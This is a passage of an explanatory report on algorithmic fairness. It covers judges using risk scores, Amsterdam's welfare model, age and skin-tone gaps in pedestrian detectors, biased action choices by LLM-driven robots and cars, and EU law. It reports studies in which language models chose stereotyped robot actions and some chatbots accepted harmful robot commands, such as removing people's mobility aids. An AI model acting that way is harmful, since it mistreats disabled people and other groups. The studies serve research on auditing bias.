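A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges departed from the recommendation not to require money bail more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar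 white defendants.

Small differences in how often judges follow a system's recommendations can lead to large differences in outcomes. If judges follow a recommendation to release 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another, people with favourable scores in the second group are twice as likely to face detention or a money bond. An auditor who examined only the scores would miss this disparity.

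Officials can also reduce a disparity. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found a 9% disparity between Black and white children in the workers' decisions, compared with 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. A smaller disparity does not prove that the workers chose the right cases. But the contrast with Kentucky shows that an auditor can learn little from a promise of human review until she compares the reviewers' decisions with the scores.

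### What to record, and when to stop

For every case, an organisation should keep the inputs, score, threshold and model version, along with the official's decision and reasons. It should later add the outcome and the result of any appeal. Group membership can be kept in a separate file that caseworkers cannot open. With these records, an auditor can tell whether a new gap comes from the applicants, the model or the officials.

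The organisation also has to investigate a random sample of people whom the model did not flag, to estimate how many cases the model misses and to guard against feedback loops. Amsterdam's 2024 letter describes a plan to add random checks to those based on suspicion, to find out whether human bias plays a part. Random checks mean investigating innocent people, so the sample should be no larger than needed for these purposes.

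Comparing the system with the old process is just as important. Lighthouse Reports states that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two. But the Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If so, the city could have compared them by recording both judgements separately.

The organisation should set its stopping rules before launch, so that disappointing results cannot influence them. It should stop using the system if the gap on its main measure exceeds the published limit, or if error rates for any group fall outside the minimum standard. It should also stop if the system does no better than the process it replaced, because there is then no benefit to justify even a small risk of discrimination. If the law, the population or the system's purpose changes, the organisation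 should check the system again before continuing to use it.

It is harder to decide what to do when the results are uncertain. Suppose a pilot includes 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flags 15% of each group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates still runs from 0.79 to 1.26, so the model could be wrongly flagging women about a quarter more often than men. Paul de Koning, who managed Smart Check's pilot, wanted about another year of testing because the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. More testing is reasonable if a wrong flag has no consequences for the applicant, as in the 2022 trial. If a wrong flag can lead to a home visit or a delayed payment, the organisation should return to testing without consequences until it has enough cases.

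Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. A month before the pilot ended, Amsterdam's executive agreed in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023) to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms and to work out how to evaluate algorithms periodically. Whoever decides whether to stop a system needs to know what will replace it. If it will be replaced by caseworkers with their own bias, the same records and limits should apply to them.

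## Where has bias been found in autonomous robots?

A robot can treat people unequally by failing to detect some of them, choosing worse actions for them, or carrying out the right action badly. Researchers have found differences between groups in all three, but nearly all the evidence comes from photographs, written scenarios and simulations rather than from robots at work.

### Detecting pedestrians

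Two early studies found that pedestrian detectors perform worse on some groups of people. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) added age and sex labels to an existing set of photographs and tested the 24 best methods from a standard benchmark. All 24 missed children more often than adults, but the differences by sex were not statistically significant. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) examined skin tone in BDD100K, a large collection of street images, and divided skin types at the same point as *Gender Shades*. Detectors did worse on darker-skinned pedestrians, and neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

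The methods Brandão tested are now largely out of date. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 images from four collections, including BDD100K, in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. Two people labelled the pedestrians' age and sex, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers used only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. A detector draws a box around each person it finds. The researchers counted a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the correct one was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

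On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The table shows each detector's results from a check that used a random 80% of the adults. The first four detectors recognise many kinds of object, and the last four specialise in pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
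| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.4% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

Replacing PRNet with Faster R-CNN would cut the miss rate for children by more than half, but widen the gap between children and adults from 17 percentage points to 21. The change would be less fair under equal opportunity, which compares miss rates between groups, but fairer under minimax fairness, which is based on the miss rate of the worst-off group.

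The likely cause is size, since children take up less of an image and Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians detectors missed also tended to be small. These misses are no less dangerous, because a child is closer to the car than an adult who appears the same height in the image. For example, a child 1.2 metres tall fills 50 pixels at two-thirds of the distance at which an adult 1.8 metres tall does. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would show whether anything besides size contributes.

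Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. The gap between adults and children hardly changed when the researchers discarded up to 80% of the adults, so it does not depend on the ratio of adults to children in the test images. This check cannot show whether training the detectors on more images of children would help.

The gap in miss rates between children and adults was wider at night (25.5 percentage points) than by day (22.5). Both figures are larger than the overall gap of 20.1, which is another effect of pooling. Detectors missed more of both groups at night, and children made up a smaller share of the people in the night images, so those images raised the overall miss rate more for adults than for children.

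Differences by sex also appeared mainly at night. In an early version of the study, detectors missed about 20% of both men and women during the day, but 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women at night. The later version also found that detectors missed women more often than men in the dark.

Rain raised miss rates for both children and adults, but the gap between them stayed at about 21 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may slightly reduce bias, because three of the detectors no longer showed a statistically significant gap. A simpler explanation is that the rain images contain too few children for the gap to reach significance. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect if there were only 20 of them.

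### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The early version of the same study also reported that detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones. Nearly all of this 7.5-point gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six had an average gap of 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also missed the same share of dark-skinned pedestrians, 38.78%, which is odd for two different detectors and may point to a mistake in how the researchers processed the images.

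In the later version, neither of these detectors missed more than 5.3% of dark-skinned pedestrians at any level of image contrast. The average gap across all eight detectors was 0.4 points. The three detectors with a significant difference all missed light-skinned people more often. The early figure is therefore poor evidence that pedestrian detectors disadvantage dark-skinned people.

Li and colleagues' later result does not refute that of Wilson and colleagues, who tested other detectors. But both studies used BDD100K, so a detector can evidently handle those images without a large performance gap between skin tones. Li and colleagues had skin-tone labels only for BDD100K, with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so their result may not hold for other image collections.

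### Posture and hidden legs

A pedestrian's posture also affects how well detectors find them. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The images came with the positions of each person's joints, so software could work out how people were standing and which parts of their bodies were hidden. The table shows the average gaps when the detectors accepted any detection with a score of at least 0.25.

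| Missed more often | Compared with | Gap in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same part visible | 4.7 points |
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 points |
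| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 points |

The gaps for posture are fairly small, but the one for side views matters because people seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car.

Posture may be linked to protected traits such as age and disability, though it is not one itself. A parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child, and a wheelchair user doesn't have the stride of a person walking. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had no labels for age or disability, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

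The gaps change with the threshold, the minimum score a detection needs to be accepted. When YOLOv12-X, one of the general-purpose detectors, accepted every detection, its miss rate was 4.6 percentage points higher for people with their legs together. When it accepted only detections scoring at least 0.75, the gap was 15.7 points. Raising the threshold to prevent needless braking may therefore make the robot less fair as well as less cautious.

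Extra training can reduce some biases while increasing others. When the researchers trained a smaller version of YOLOv12 further on pedestrian images, its gaps for legs, elbows and hidden joints narrowed, but its gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points. Similarly, correcting one bias in Amsterdam's welfare model enlarged others.

### Finding the "doctor" or the "criminal"

Some robots have to find a person or object that matches a description. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot that used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. According to the summary in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), the robot picked women as "doctors" significantly less often than men, picked Black people as "human" less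 often than people of other races, and acted on commands that mentioned a "criminal".

As with the *FairLens* questions that no photograph can answer, the robot should refuse that command. Even if it chose people of each race equally often, it would accuse them at random. Hundt and colleagues similarly concluded that "merely correcting disparities will be insufficient".

The experiment shows what such a model can do when given a bad command, but not how often a working robot would receive one. Azeem and colleagues point out that it covered a small set of tasks unlike the work robots usually do among people.

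### Language models that choose a robot's actions

Azeem and colleagues turned to more typical tasks, such as deciding how far to stand from someone or whom to ask for help. They followed the method of SayCan, a system that gives a robot a fixed list of possible actions and uses a language model to choose among them. If *i* is the instruction and *l* is the description of an action, the model calculates

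P(*l* ∣ *i*),

the probability that the description completes the instruction. SayCan multiplies this by the probability that the robot can carry out the action. The researchers assumed that the robot could perform every action equally well, so it would simply choose the most probable description.

For example, one instruction lists three distances a robot can keep from a person (close, moderate or far) and leaves the model to fill in the distance for "a German person". The researchers replaced "German" with dozens of other descriptions, covering sex, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. They did the same for 15 other tasks. They tested Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a local computer, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

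| Robot's task | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how far to trust a co-worker | Low trust for blind, paralysed, "mute" and "gypsy" people | Low trust for Black people and several nationalities |
| Choose a facial expression | Sadness for blind and paralysed people | Disgust for Jewish, Muslim, Christian and Iraqi people |
| Predict whose office is dirty | "Gypsy" people, people with ADHD, children and teenagers | Black people |

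The researchers included offensive words on purpose, because a user might say them to a robot. The models linked "gypsy" people, but not "Romani" people, to dirty rooms. The two words refer to the same group, so an auditor who tested only the polite term would have missed this.

In other tasks GPT-3.5 had to choose between two people, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of naming them. It almost always chose a non-disabled person to carry a heavy box, whatever the other person's disability was. That makes sense if the other person is paralysed but not if they are deaf. It also usually chose a non-disabled person to cook dinner.

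Some of the differences favoured disadvantaged groups. GPT-3.5 favoured disabled guests when choosing whose luggage to carry in a hotel. In a rescue, it gave low priority to white and able-bodied people. Azeem and colleagues see this as mostly positive, because disasters often hit other groups harder. But a white person trapped under rubble could reasonably object to waiting longer because of race, when the robot could prioritise people by their injuries instead.

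Mistral 7B's answers varied less between groups. This may not mean it was fairer, because a model that handles a task poorly can also give everyone similar answers.

In the tests, both models had to pick from a list, usually without an option such as "it depends", and were told each person's identity. A robot that did not know people's identities could not respond to them in the same way, but Azeem and colleagues answer that a robot might learn them from conversation or from software that describes what its camera sees.

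In a separate test in December 2023, the researchers asked four chatbots to judge whether a robot should carry out various tasks, 31 of which were harmful. Microsoft's Copilot accepted one of the harmful tasks, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. The only harmful task all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without their permission. Even if a robot obeyed that command no matter who gave it, the harm would fall on disabled people.

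### Would the car stop?

In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on whether a car should stop for a pedestrian about to cross, to see whether the models had learned the habits of human drivers. An American study had found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross.

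The first experiment was a paired-input test of Qwen-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o. The researchers turned real street images into 3,157 written scenes, removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex, and then added descriptions of the person.

Qwen-3 had by far the largest differences. It stopped in 92% of scenes that did not mention the pedestrian's sex, 61% of scenes where the pedestrian was a woman, and 10% of scenes where the pedestrian was paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability description except "paralysed", where it stopped 95% of the time. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men. Most of GPT-4o's differences were not significant, and some of the significant ones were as small as half a percentage point.

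The figure for paralysed pedestrians calls for caution because Qwen-3 may have been responding partly to a seemingly contradictory scene, in which a paralysed person steps into the road. That explanation does not apply to the figure for women.

The second experiment used images. The researchers could not change only the pedestrian in a photograph, so they prompted each model to estimate the person's traits and, separately, to decide whether the car should stop. They then compared each model's stopping decisions across the traits it had estimated. To make the scenes comparable, they used only images in which the model had classified the person as intending to cross and needing the car to stop.

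| Model | Stopped for people it took to be … | … compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | Women: 35% | Men: 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Fair-skinned: 7% | Dark-skinned: 0% |
| SPHINX | Black: 20% | White: 10% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Indian: 50% | Most other ethnicities: under 4% |

These results only weakly support the idea that models inherit human bias. Qwen-2.5-VL's preference for fair skin resembles the American drivers' behaviour, but SPHINX stopped twice as often for people it classified as Black. Qwen-3 stopped less often for women in text, while Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for them in images. Yoldas and colleagues also acknowledge that the scene could affect the image test's results. If a model tends to label people as women on busy shopping streets and also tends to stop there, it will appear to favour women.

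The low stopping rates are a bigger concern than the gaps, because closing the gaps would not make any of the models fit to drive. Each model had just classified the pedestrian as needing the car to stop, yet the typical stopping rate ranged from 30% for Qwen-3-VL to 1% for LLaVA-NeXT.

All the models except GPT-4o had about 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because a car might have to run its model on board. Apart from an overlap in the Mistral family, the models are newer than those Azeem and colleagues used to test for discrimination, but they are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The results may not apply to a model that a manufacturer trained specifically to drive.

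The study strengthens one part of the earlier argument about robots learning people's identities. Qwen-3-VL, which wrote the original scene descriptions, mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being asked. A car that converts camera images into text could therefore pass such details to the model that makes the decision.

One remedy is to remove personal traits from the text given to the models, since they tended to stop more often without this information. But Mistral stopped less often when the person's sex was left out, and some traits are relevant to driving. For example, a pedestrian who uses a wheelchair may need more time to cross. Leaving out the wheelchair would prevent the model from treating that person worse because of it, but also from waiting longer.

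GPT-4o refused to guess people's ethnicity or sex from images, so the researchers had to leave it out of the second experiment. This kind of safeguard can prevent auditors from checking a model for bias.

### Learning and planning

A robot can choose the right action but perform it better for some people than for others. Evans, Leonetti and Brandão studied this problem in *Bias and Performance Disparities in Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025). In reinforcement learning, software practises a task and receives a reward when it does well. A simulated assistive robot performed differently for people with different waist circumferences, according to the abstract in *Robots, safety, and bias*, a list of publications from the research group Civic and Responsible AI. The two causes were unequal practice with different bodies and physical characteristics that can make the task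 itself harder.

The two causes need different remedies. Suppose a robot that helps people dress has practised with nine slim bodies for every large one, and succeeds with 95% of slim users and 80% of large ones. If equal practice raises the success rate for large users to 94%, the main problem was too little practice with large bodies. If the rate stops rising at 83%, the robot may need a longer arm or a different way of moving.

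Robots can also learn by copying people. In their survey *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) explain that a robot trained on human walking paths might pick up patterns related to sex, even if its data never mention sex and no human could see the patterns. Movements can then act as a proxy for sex, just as postcodes can act as a proxy for other traits.

A robot's planning can produce disparities between social groups even without information about individuals. Brandão's *Socially Fair Coverage* (2021) simulated robots that had to cover a whole area, for example after a disaster. Common planning methods, especially those that minimise the average waiting time, treated social groups unequally because the groups lived in different places.

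In an invented example, a robot must visit 900 people in a city centre and 100 in an outlying district after a disaster, and each area takes an hour. The average wait is 1.1 hours if the robot visits the centre first and 1.9 hours if it visits the outlying district first. A planner that minimises the average wait will therefore always choose the centre first, and people in the outlying district will wait twice as long. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, that group will be served last after every disaster.

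### From test images to the street

A car can miss a child in one image and still avoid hitting her, because its camera takes many images a second and the software may detect her in the next. If the misses that Li and colleagues measured were independent from image to image, the chance of missing someone three times in a row would be 8.5% for a child and 1.3% for an adult. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 7, but a child would be more than six times as likely as an adult to go unnoticed, up from less than twice as likely in a single image. Real misses are not independent, because a child who is small and badly lit in one image will usually look much the same in the next, so repeated images help less than this calculation suggests.

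Many vehicles also have radar or laser sensors, which do not rely on daylight and might reduce the gaps that appear at night, but the detector studies described here do not establish by how much. Extra sensors can also introduce problems. Yoldas and colleagues cite research in which detectors that combined ordinary and thermal images generalised poorly because their training data were unbalanced.

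The eight detectors in Li and colleagues' study are publicly available research models. Manufacturers may use better ones, and an emergency braking system might stop a car even if a language model's output was to keep driving. A miss rate of 44% therefore shouldn't be treated as a child's risk on the road. The gap may still exist in manufacturers' systems, though, since all 24 of the older methods and all eight of the newer ones had the same difficulty detecting small figures.

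None of these experiments compared collisions or near misses between groups on real streets, which would be more convincing evidence. The 32% longer wait for Black pedestrians comes from a field study of human drivers. Collision records alone would not be enough. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has hit two children and 20 adults. If children were 3% of the pedestrians the cars met, a child's risk was about three times an adult's, but if they were 10%, it was slightly lower. With only two children hit, either result could be due to chance. A company would also need to record how many people of each age its cars encountered, and how often the cars braked late.

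A car that yields less often to one group can also endanger people in that group without hitting them. Yoldas and colleagues note that people who wait too long for a gap in traffic may lose patience and take greater risks.

None of these experiments tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. Such models now control many robots. A test like the one based on SayCan is hard to apply to them because they may not provide a list of described actions whose probabilities an auditor can compare. The auditor would instead have to repeat the same request many times with different people in front of the robot, and measure how close it comes to them, how fast it moves and how often it succeeds.

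## How is a fairness check chosen for a robot?

An auditor can measure how far a robot stays from different people, how fast it moves around them and how often it succeeds with them, but someone has to decide which of these measures matter. Choosing a check for a robot differs from choosing one for loan or hiring decisions because a robot's mistakes can injure people who never applied for anything. A robot also makes decisions in such quick succession that a mistake may be harmless if the next decision corrects it, and a pedestrian may never learn that a car almost failed to see her.

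A robot usually has no record of a person's age or race. Londoño and colleagues point out that most robots learn from raw sensor data, not from recorded traits. A manufacturer can still test its robot for bias without having it guess people's race. It can recruit volunteers who state their own age, sex and disabilities, and keep that information out of the robot. For a robot that serves whole districts, census figures may be enough.

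### Errors in sequence

Suppose a detector misses 10% of children and 5% of adults in each camera frame, and a car fails to brake only if it misses someone in three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, for a child and 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, for an adult. A child is twice as likely as an adult to be missed in one frame but eight times as likely to be missed in all three, while the gap between their chances shrinks from 5 percentage points to less than 0.1. An auditor would therefore conclude that the extra frames made the car fairer if they reported only the gap, and less fair if they reported only the ratio.

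However, real misses tend to persist from one frame to the next. If *m* is the miss rate per frame and *c* is the chance that a miss is followed by another, the chance of three misses in a row is *m* × *c*².

| Chance of missing someone again | Child missed three times | Adult missed three times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in any frame (independent) | 0.1% | 0.0125% | 8 |
| 80% for both | 6.4% | 3.2% | 2 |
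| 80% for children, 40% for adults | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 100% for both | 10% | 5% | 2 |

The miss rates per frame are the same in every row. The first and third rows also have the same ratio, but the detector in the third row overlooks children 64 times as often as the one in the first. An auditor therefore has to measure whole encounters between the car and a person, and report each group's rate as well as the ratio.

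### A self-driving car

For a self-driving car, the main check should compare how often it fails to detect children in time to stop with how often it fails to detect adults in time, at the same distance and in the same light. The Fairness Compass would also lead to a comparison of miss rates, but it treats each decision separately. A car that brakes hard from 50 km/h travels about 14 metres before it stops, so if it first detects a child at 12 metres, the auditor should count that as a miss.

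Without matching by distance, the test can produce a false gap between children and adults. Suppose a detector misses 2% of people within 30 metres and 20% of people farther away, whatever their age. If 80% of the children in the test are far away and 80% of the adults are close, the detector misses 16.4% of the children and 5.6% of the adults. Matching by distance removes this gap. The auditor should not also match people by their height in the image. Doing so can help explain a gap, but it can also hide misses that happen because children are short, and the car has to stop for a child at the same distance as for an adult. The auditor should also report unmatched rates from real streets, because children may more often appear suddenly at close range.

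A car that overlooks 10% of people in every group has equal miss rates but is still dangerous, so a fairness check should also limit harm. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the transport minister, concluded that licensing self-driving cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. But total harm can fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 90 adults and 10 children a year, and self-driving cars would injure 40 adults and 15 children. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 55, but more children would be injured. The requirement to cause less harm than human drivers should therefore apply to each group separately.

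Setting that limit is partly a political choice. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) acknowledges that no evidence can settle how safe is safe enough, and that self-driving cars will change both the size of the risks and who bears them. It recommends that the regulator collect data on fairness as well as safety, and that companies report how well their training data match the conditions in which their cars will drive.

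### A delivery or rescue robot

A rescue drone may detect everyone equally well and still find some groups more often because of where it flies. Brandão (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, gives the example of a drone that searches for disaster victims in Oxford. It uses census data to find crowded areas and must return to its base before its battery runs out. If it searches near a base in the city centre, it finds mostly young people, many of them students. Older people live farther out and are more scattered. Rescuers often give priority to those most at risk, who may include older people, so an efficient route can conflict with the purpose of the mission.

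Brandão looked for drone routes that found many people and also matched the city's age distribution. The closer the match, the fewer people the drone found, and no route matched exactly. Some fairness rules helped nobody. For example, requiring equal numbers of men and women led the drone to find fewer of both than demographic parity did, another case of levelling down.

Standard route planners also handle such rules poorly because they add up a separate value for each step, and the age mix of the people along a route is not such a sum. Brandão reports that a step-by-step approximation made the result twice as unfair.

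The best main check for these robots is to compare coverage and waiting times across areas with similar needs. Coverage is the share of each area's people whom the robot has reached. This check requires no personal data or census. If census figures are available, the operator should also compare age and ethnic groups, since a district's average can hide differences within it. Areas with collapsed buildings should still come first.

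The comparison should cover every stage of the mission, because a mission may end early. In the earlier example, 900 people live in a city centre and 100 in an outlying district, and each area takes an hour to search. If the battery fails after an hour, a robot that started in the centre has reached 900 people, none of them in the outlying district. A robot that spent half an hour in each area has reached half the people in both, but only 500 in total. Whoever runs the mission has to decide whether reaching 400 fewer people is acceptable.

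Sometimes a better planner reduces the loss. According to an abstract listed by Civic and Responsible AI, Brandão later developed a method that limits unfairness at every point in time. It covered the area faster overall than earlier fairness methods and kept waiting times fair across several social groups. The same list describes simulations of delivery drones whose noise reached annoying levels far from their warehouses. Drone operators should therefore compare both noise and delivery speed across areas.

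### A robot that shares out work

A factory robot that brings parts to two workers may raise output by serving the faster one more often, but the slower worker may then stop trusting it. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, give each person a guaranteed minimum share. Their method comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Here, each teammate takes the place of a machine. With two people and a minimum share of 25%, the method works as follows:

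1. The robot gives each person one turn and records how well it went on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It gives each person a score, which is their average result so far plus 2√(ln *T* / *n*). *T* is the number of turns in the whole task and *n* is the number this person has had.
3. It divides the remaining turns into blocks of four. The first turn in each block always goes to one person and the third to the other.
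4. The second and fourth turns go to whoever has the higher score at the time.

The square root is larger for people who have had few turns, so the robot doesn't stop choosing someone after a bad start. Suppose the task has 30 turns. Someone with an average of 0.8 after ten turns has a score of 0.8 + 1.17, or 1.97. Someone with an average of 0.5 after four turns has a score of 0.5 + 1.84, or 2.34, and gets the next free turn.

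In another version, the robot assigns half the turns by score and the other half by lot. Each person can expect at least a quarter of the turns, but an unlucky person may get fewer. Claure and colleagues proved that both versions do nearly as well over time as a robot that is told at the start who is best. The comparison robot must also respect the minimum shares, so the proof doesn't show that these shares leave performance unaffected.

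One experiment tested how people react by having pairs of strangers play Tetris together online while software decided who controlled the pieces. The 282 participants played with each player guaranteed at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns. The weaker players trusted the system more at 33% than at 25%. Team scores did not differ significantly, though the median score was highest when both players got equal turns.

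The evidence for the effect on trust is modest. The paper reports a 2.5% probability that chance alone would produce such differences in trust, but its test statistic implies 4.5%. Ratings of the system's fairness did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and the experiment used no physical robot.

When a robot hands out help, attention or practice, a sensible main check is whether each person gets a minimum share. This check protects people without requiring the robot to know which group they belong to, and it gives the robot evidence about everyone's skill. The employer should also compare the shares of different groups, in case the robot measures some people's work badly. If the robot hands out unpleasant work, each person needs a maximum share instead.

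### The robot that kept choosing Mary

In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that assigned work without any such limit. A model that processes images and text had to choose which of two human resources staff should receive a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave. Their profiles read "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and "Mary, 55 years old, American", and their offices were equally far away. Over 100 runs, all three OpenAI models in the study consistently chose Mary. The researchers suggest that she seemed more experienced.

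The test cannot show which trait mattered, because the profiles differed in name, sex, age and origin. The paper's example prompt also contains a sample answer that picks the second person, and Mary was second. Swapping the order of the profiles, as Azeem and colleagues did, would have shown how much this mattered.

To measure the unfairness, Liu and colleagues compare the expected burden *g* on people from different groups, *a* and *a*′, in the same context *x*, such as the same type of document:

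*L* = log of the largest value of E[*g* ∣ *x*, *a*] / E[*g* ∣ *x*, *a*′].

*L* is zero when the burdens are equal. Suppose Mary gets 75% of the sick-leave documents and 25% of the holiday documents, and Tom gets the rest. In each context, one person gets three times as many as the other, so *L* is log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers also define a global version that first averages over contexts. If both types of document are equally common, the global version is zero, because Mary and Tom each handle half the documents. The local version is stricter because it doesn't let such differences cancel out. Neither version has a finite value if one person gets everything.

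Their remedy comes from differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to data to limit what anyone can learn from it. A filter sometimes replaces the true details in the profiles with false ones before the model sees them. In a simplified example, the model always picks the older person, and the filter tells it correctly who is older with probability *p* and swaps the two otherwise. The privacy parameter is

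ε = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 0.7, the older person gets 70% of the documents, and both ε and *L* are 0.85. If *p* is 0.5, both are zero. Liu and colleagues prove that *L* cannot exceed ε if the burden depends only on the robot's decision. In their experiments, more noise made the choices more even, which suggests that the profiles had influenced the models.

The proof assumes that the protected traits are unrelated to the rest of the information. If a job title reveals someone's age, hiding the age may achieve little, just as deleting race achieves little when the postcode remains. Adding noise to other information, such as the type of document, is not guaranteed to help and can create a gap in the global measure.

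A much simpler solution would have been to leave out the profiles and have the robot alternate between the two offices, since delivering a document did not require anyone's age or origin. Noise is more useful when a trait has a legitimate purpose, but then false details can do harm, for example in medical care.

### A care or household robot

A care robot may serve only one person for years, so its own records cannot show whether it would treat someone else better. If a language model plans its actions, the main check should be a paired-input test of those plans before sale. The test should compare the order of the steps, any refusal to help, and the robot's distance and speed. Trials with real people are then needed to check whether the robot carries out equal plans equally well.

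Using the same plan for every user is not always fair. Azeem and colleagues note that some blind people arrange their belongings carefully so that they can find them, and a robot that tidies things into new places can disrupt that arrangement. The tester should therefore write down in advance which differences between plans are justified. In this case, the robot should follow what the user says about her belongings, since not every blind person has the same needs.

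The robot also has to meet an absolute standard, such as refusing to take away anyone's mobility aid without permission. Azeem and colleagues want any robot that fails a safety test kept out of use until its makers have found and fixed the cause. If the makers can't show that a robot is safe with every possible instruction, they may have to limit it to particular tasks.

### Whom may a car hit?

A harder question is whether a car may weigh personal traits when it cannot avoid hitting someone. The German commission presented its 20 rules on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" in an unavoidable accident, including age, sex, and physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number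 of injuries may be justifiable under the rule. Another rule puts human life before animals and property.

One argument against the ban is that traits such as age can predict injury. Suppose a car must hit either a 30-year-old, who would have a 10% chance of dying, or an 80-year-old, who would have a 40% chance. A car that minimised deaths would hit the younger person, without treating either life as worth more. Others may want the car to use age to make the opposite choice and spare the younger person, who has more years to lose.

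A ban also prevents manufacturers from deciding in advance which group to sacrifice. A rule about age would apply in every car that ran the software, unlike a single driver's choice to swerve in panic. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving adds that such decisions depend on the specific situation and on unpredictable behaviour. A programmer cannot know these factors beforehand, though a court can consider them when it judges a driver afterwards.

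Brandão proposed a different approach in 2018, according to Civic and Responsible AI. Each user would choose the ethical views the car acts on, with equality of opportunity as a constraint to prevent discrimination. The difficulty is that the pedestrian would have no say in the choice.

The ban is the better default because the case for using age doesn't settle whom to spare, and a car may misjudge someone's age. Under the ban, a car can still protect children without choosing a victim, for example by slowing down near a playground before a crash becomes unavoidable. The commission wants cars to drive defensively and to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

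An auditor can check the ban in simulation by changing only the age or sex of a person in the car's path and confirming that the car steers the same way. But this check should not take priority over the check on yielding. Yoldas and colleagues point out that cars face yielding decisions more often than such dilemmas.

### Safety law and discrimination law

Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring fairness in service robotics* that European law has no general statute on robots and does not define the term. The Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for most physical service robots, and separate rules cover toys and medical devices. These laws mainly concern whether a product is safe enough, while discrimination law covers unequal treatment.

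A robot's unfair behavior can raise an issue under safety law but not discrimination law, or the reverse. If a car detects children later than adults, safety law is more likely to apply, because the EU's ban on age discrimination covers mainly employment. A warehouse robot that gives older workers all the unpleasant jobs may injure nobody, but the workers can rely on employment discrimination law. A household robot that keeps farther away from Muslim visitors may violate neither kind of law, though national laws may go further.

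Safety standards can also overlook differences between bodies. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues give the example of exoskeletons, which are wearable frames that support movement. If the designers ignore differences in breasts and pelvises, the device may help men more than women. From research in law, ethics and robotics, they identify four dimensions of fairness for service robots:

| Dimension | What it means for a robot | Law that covers part of it |
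|---|---|---|
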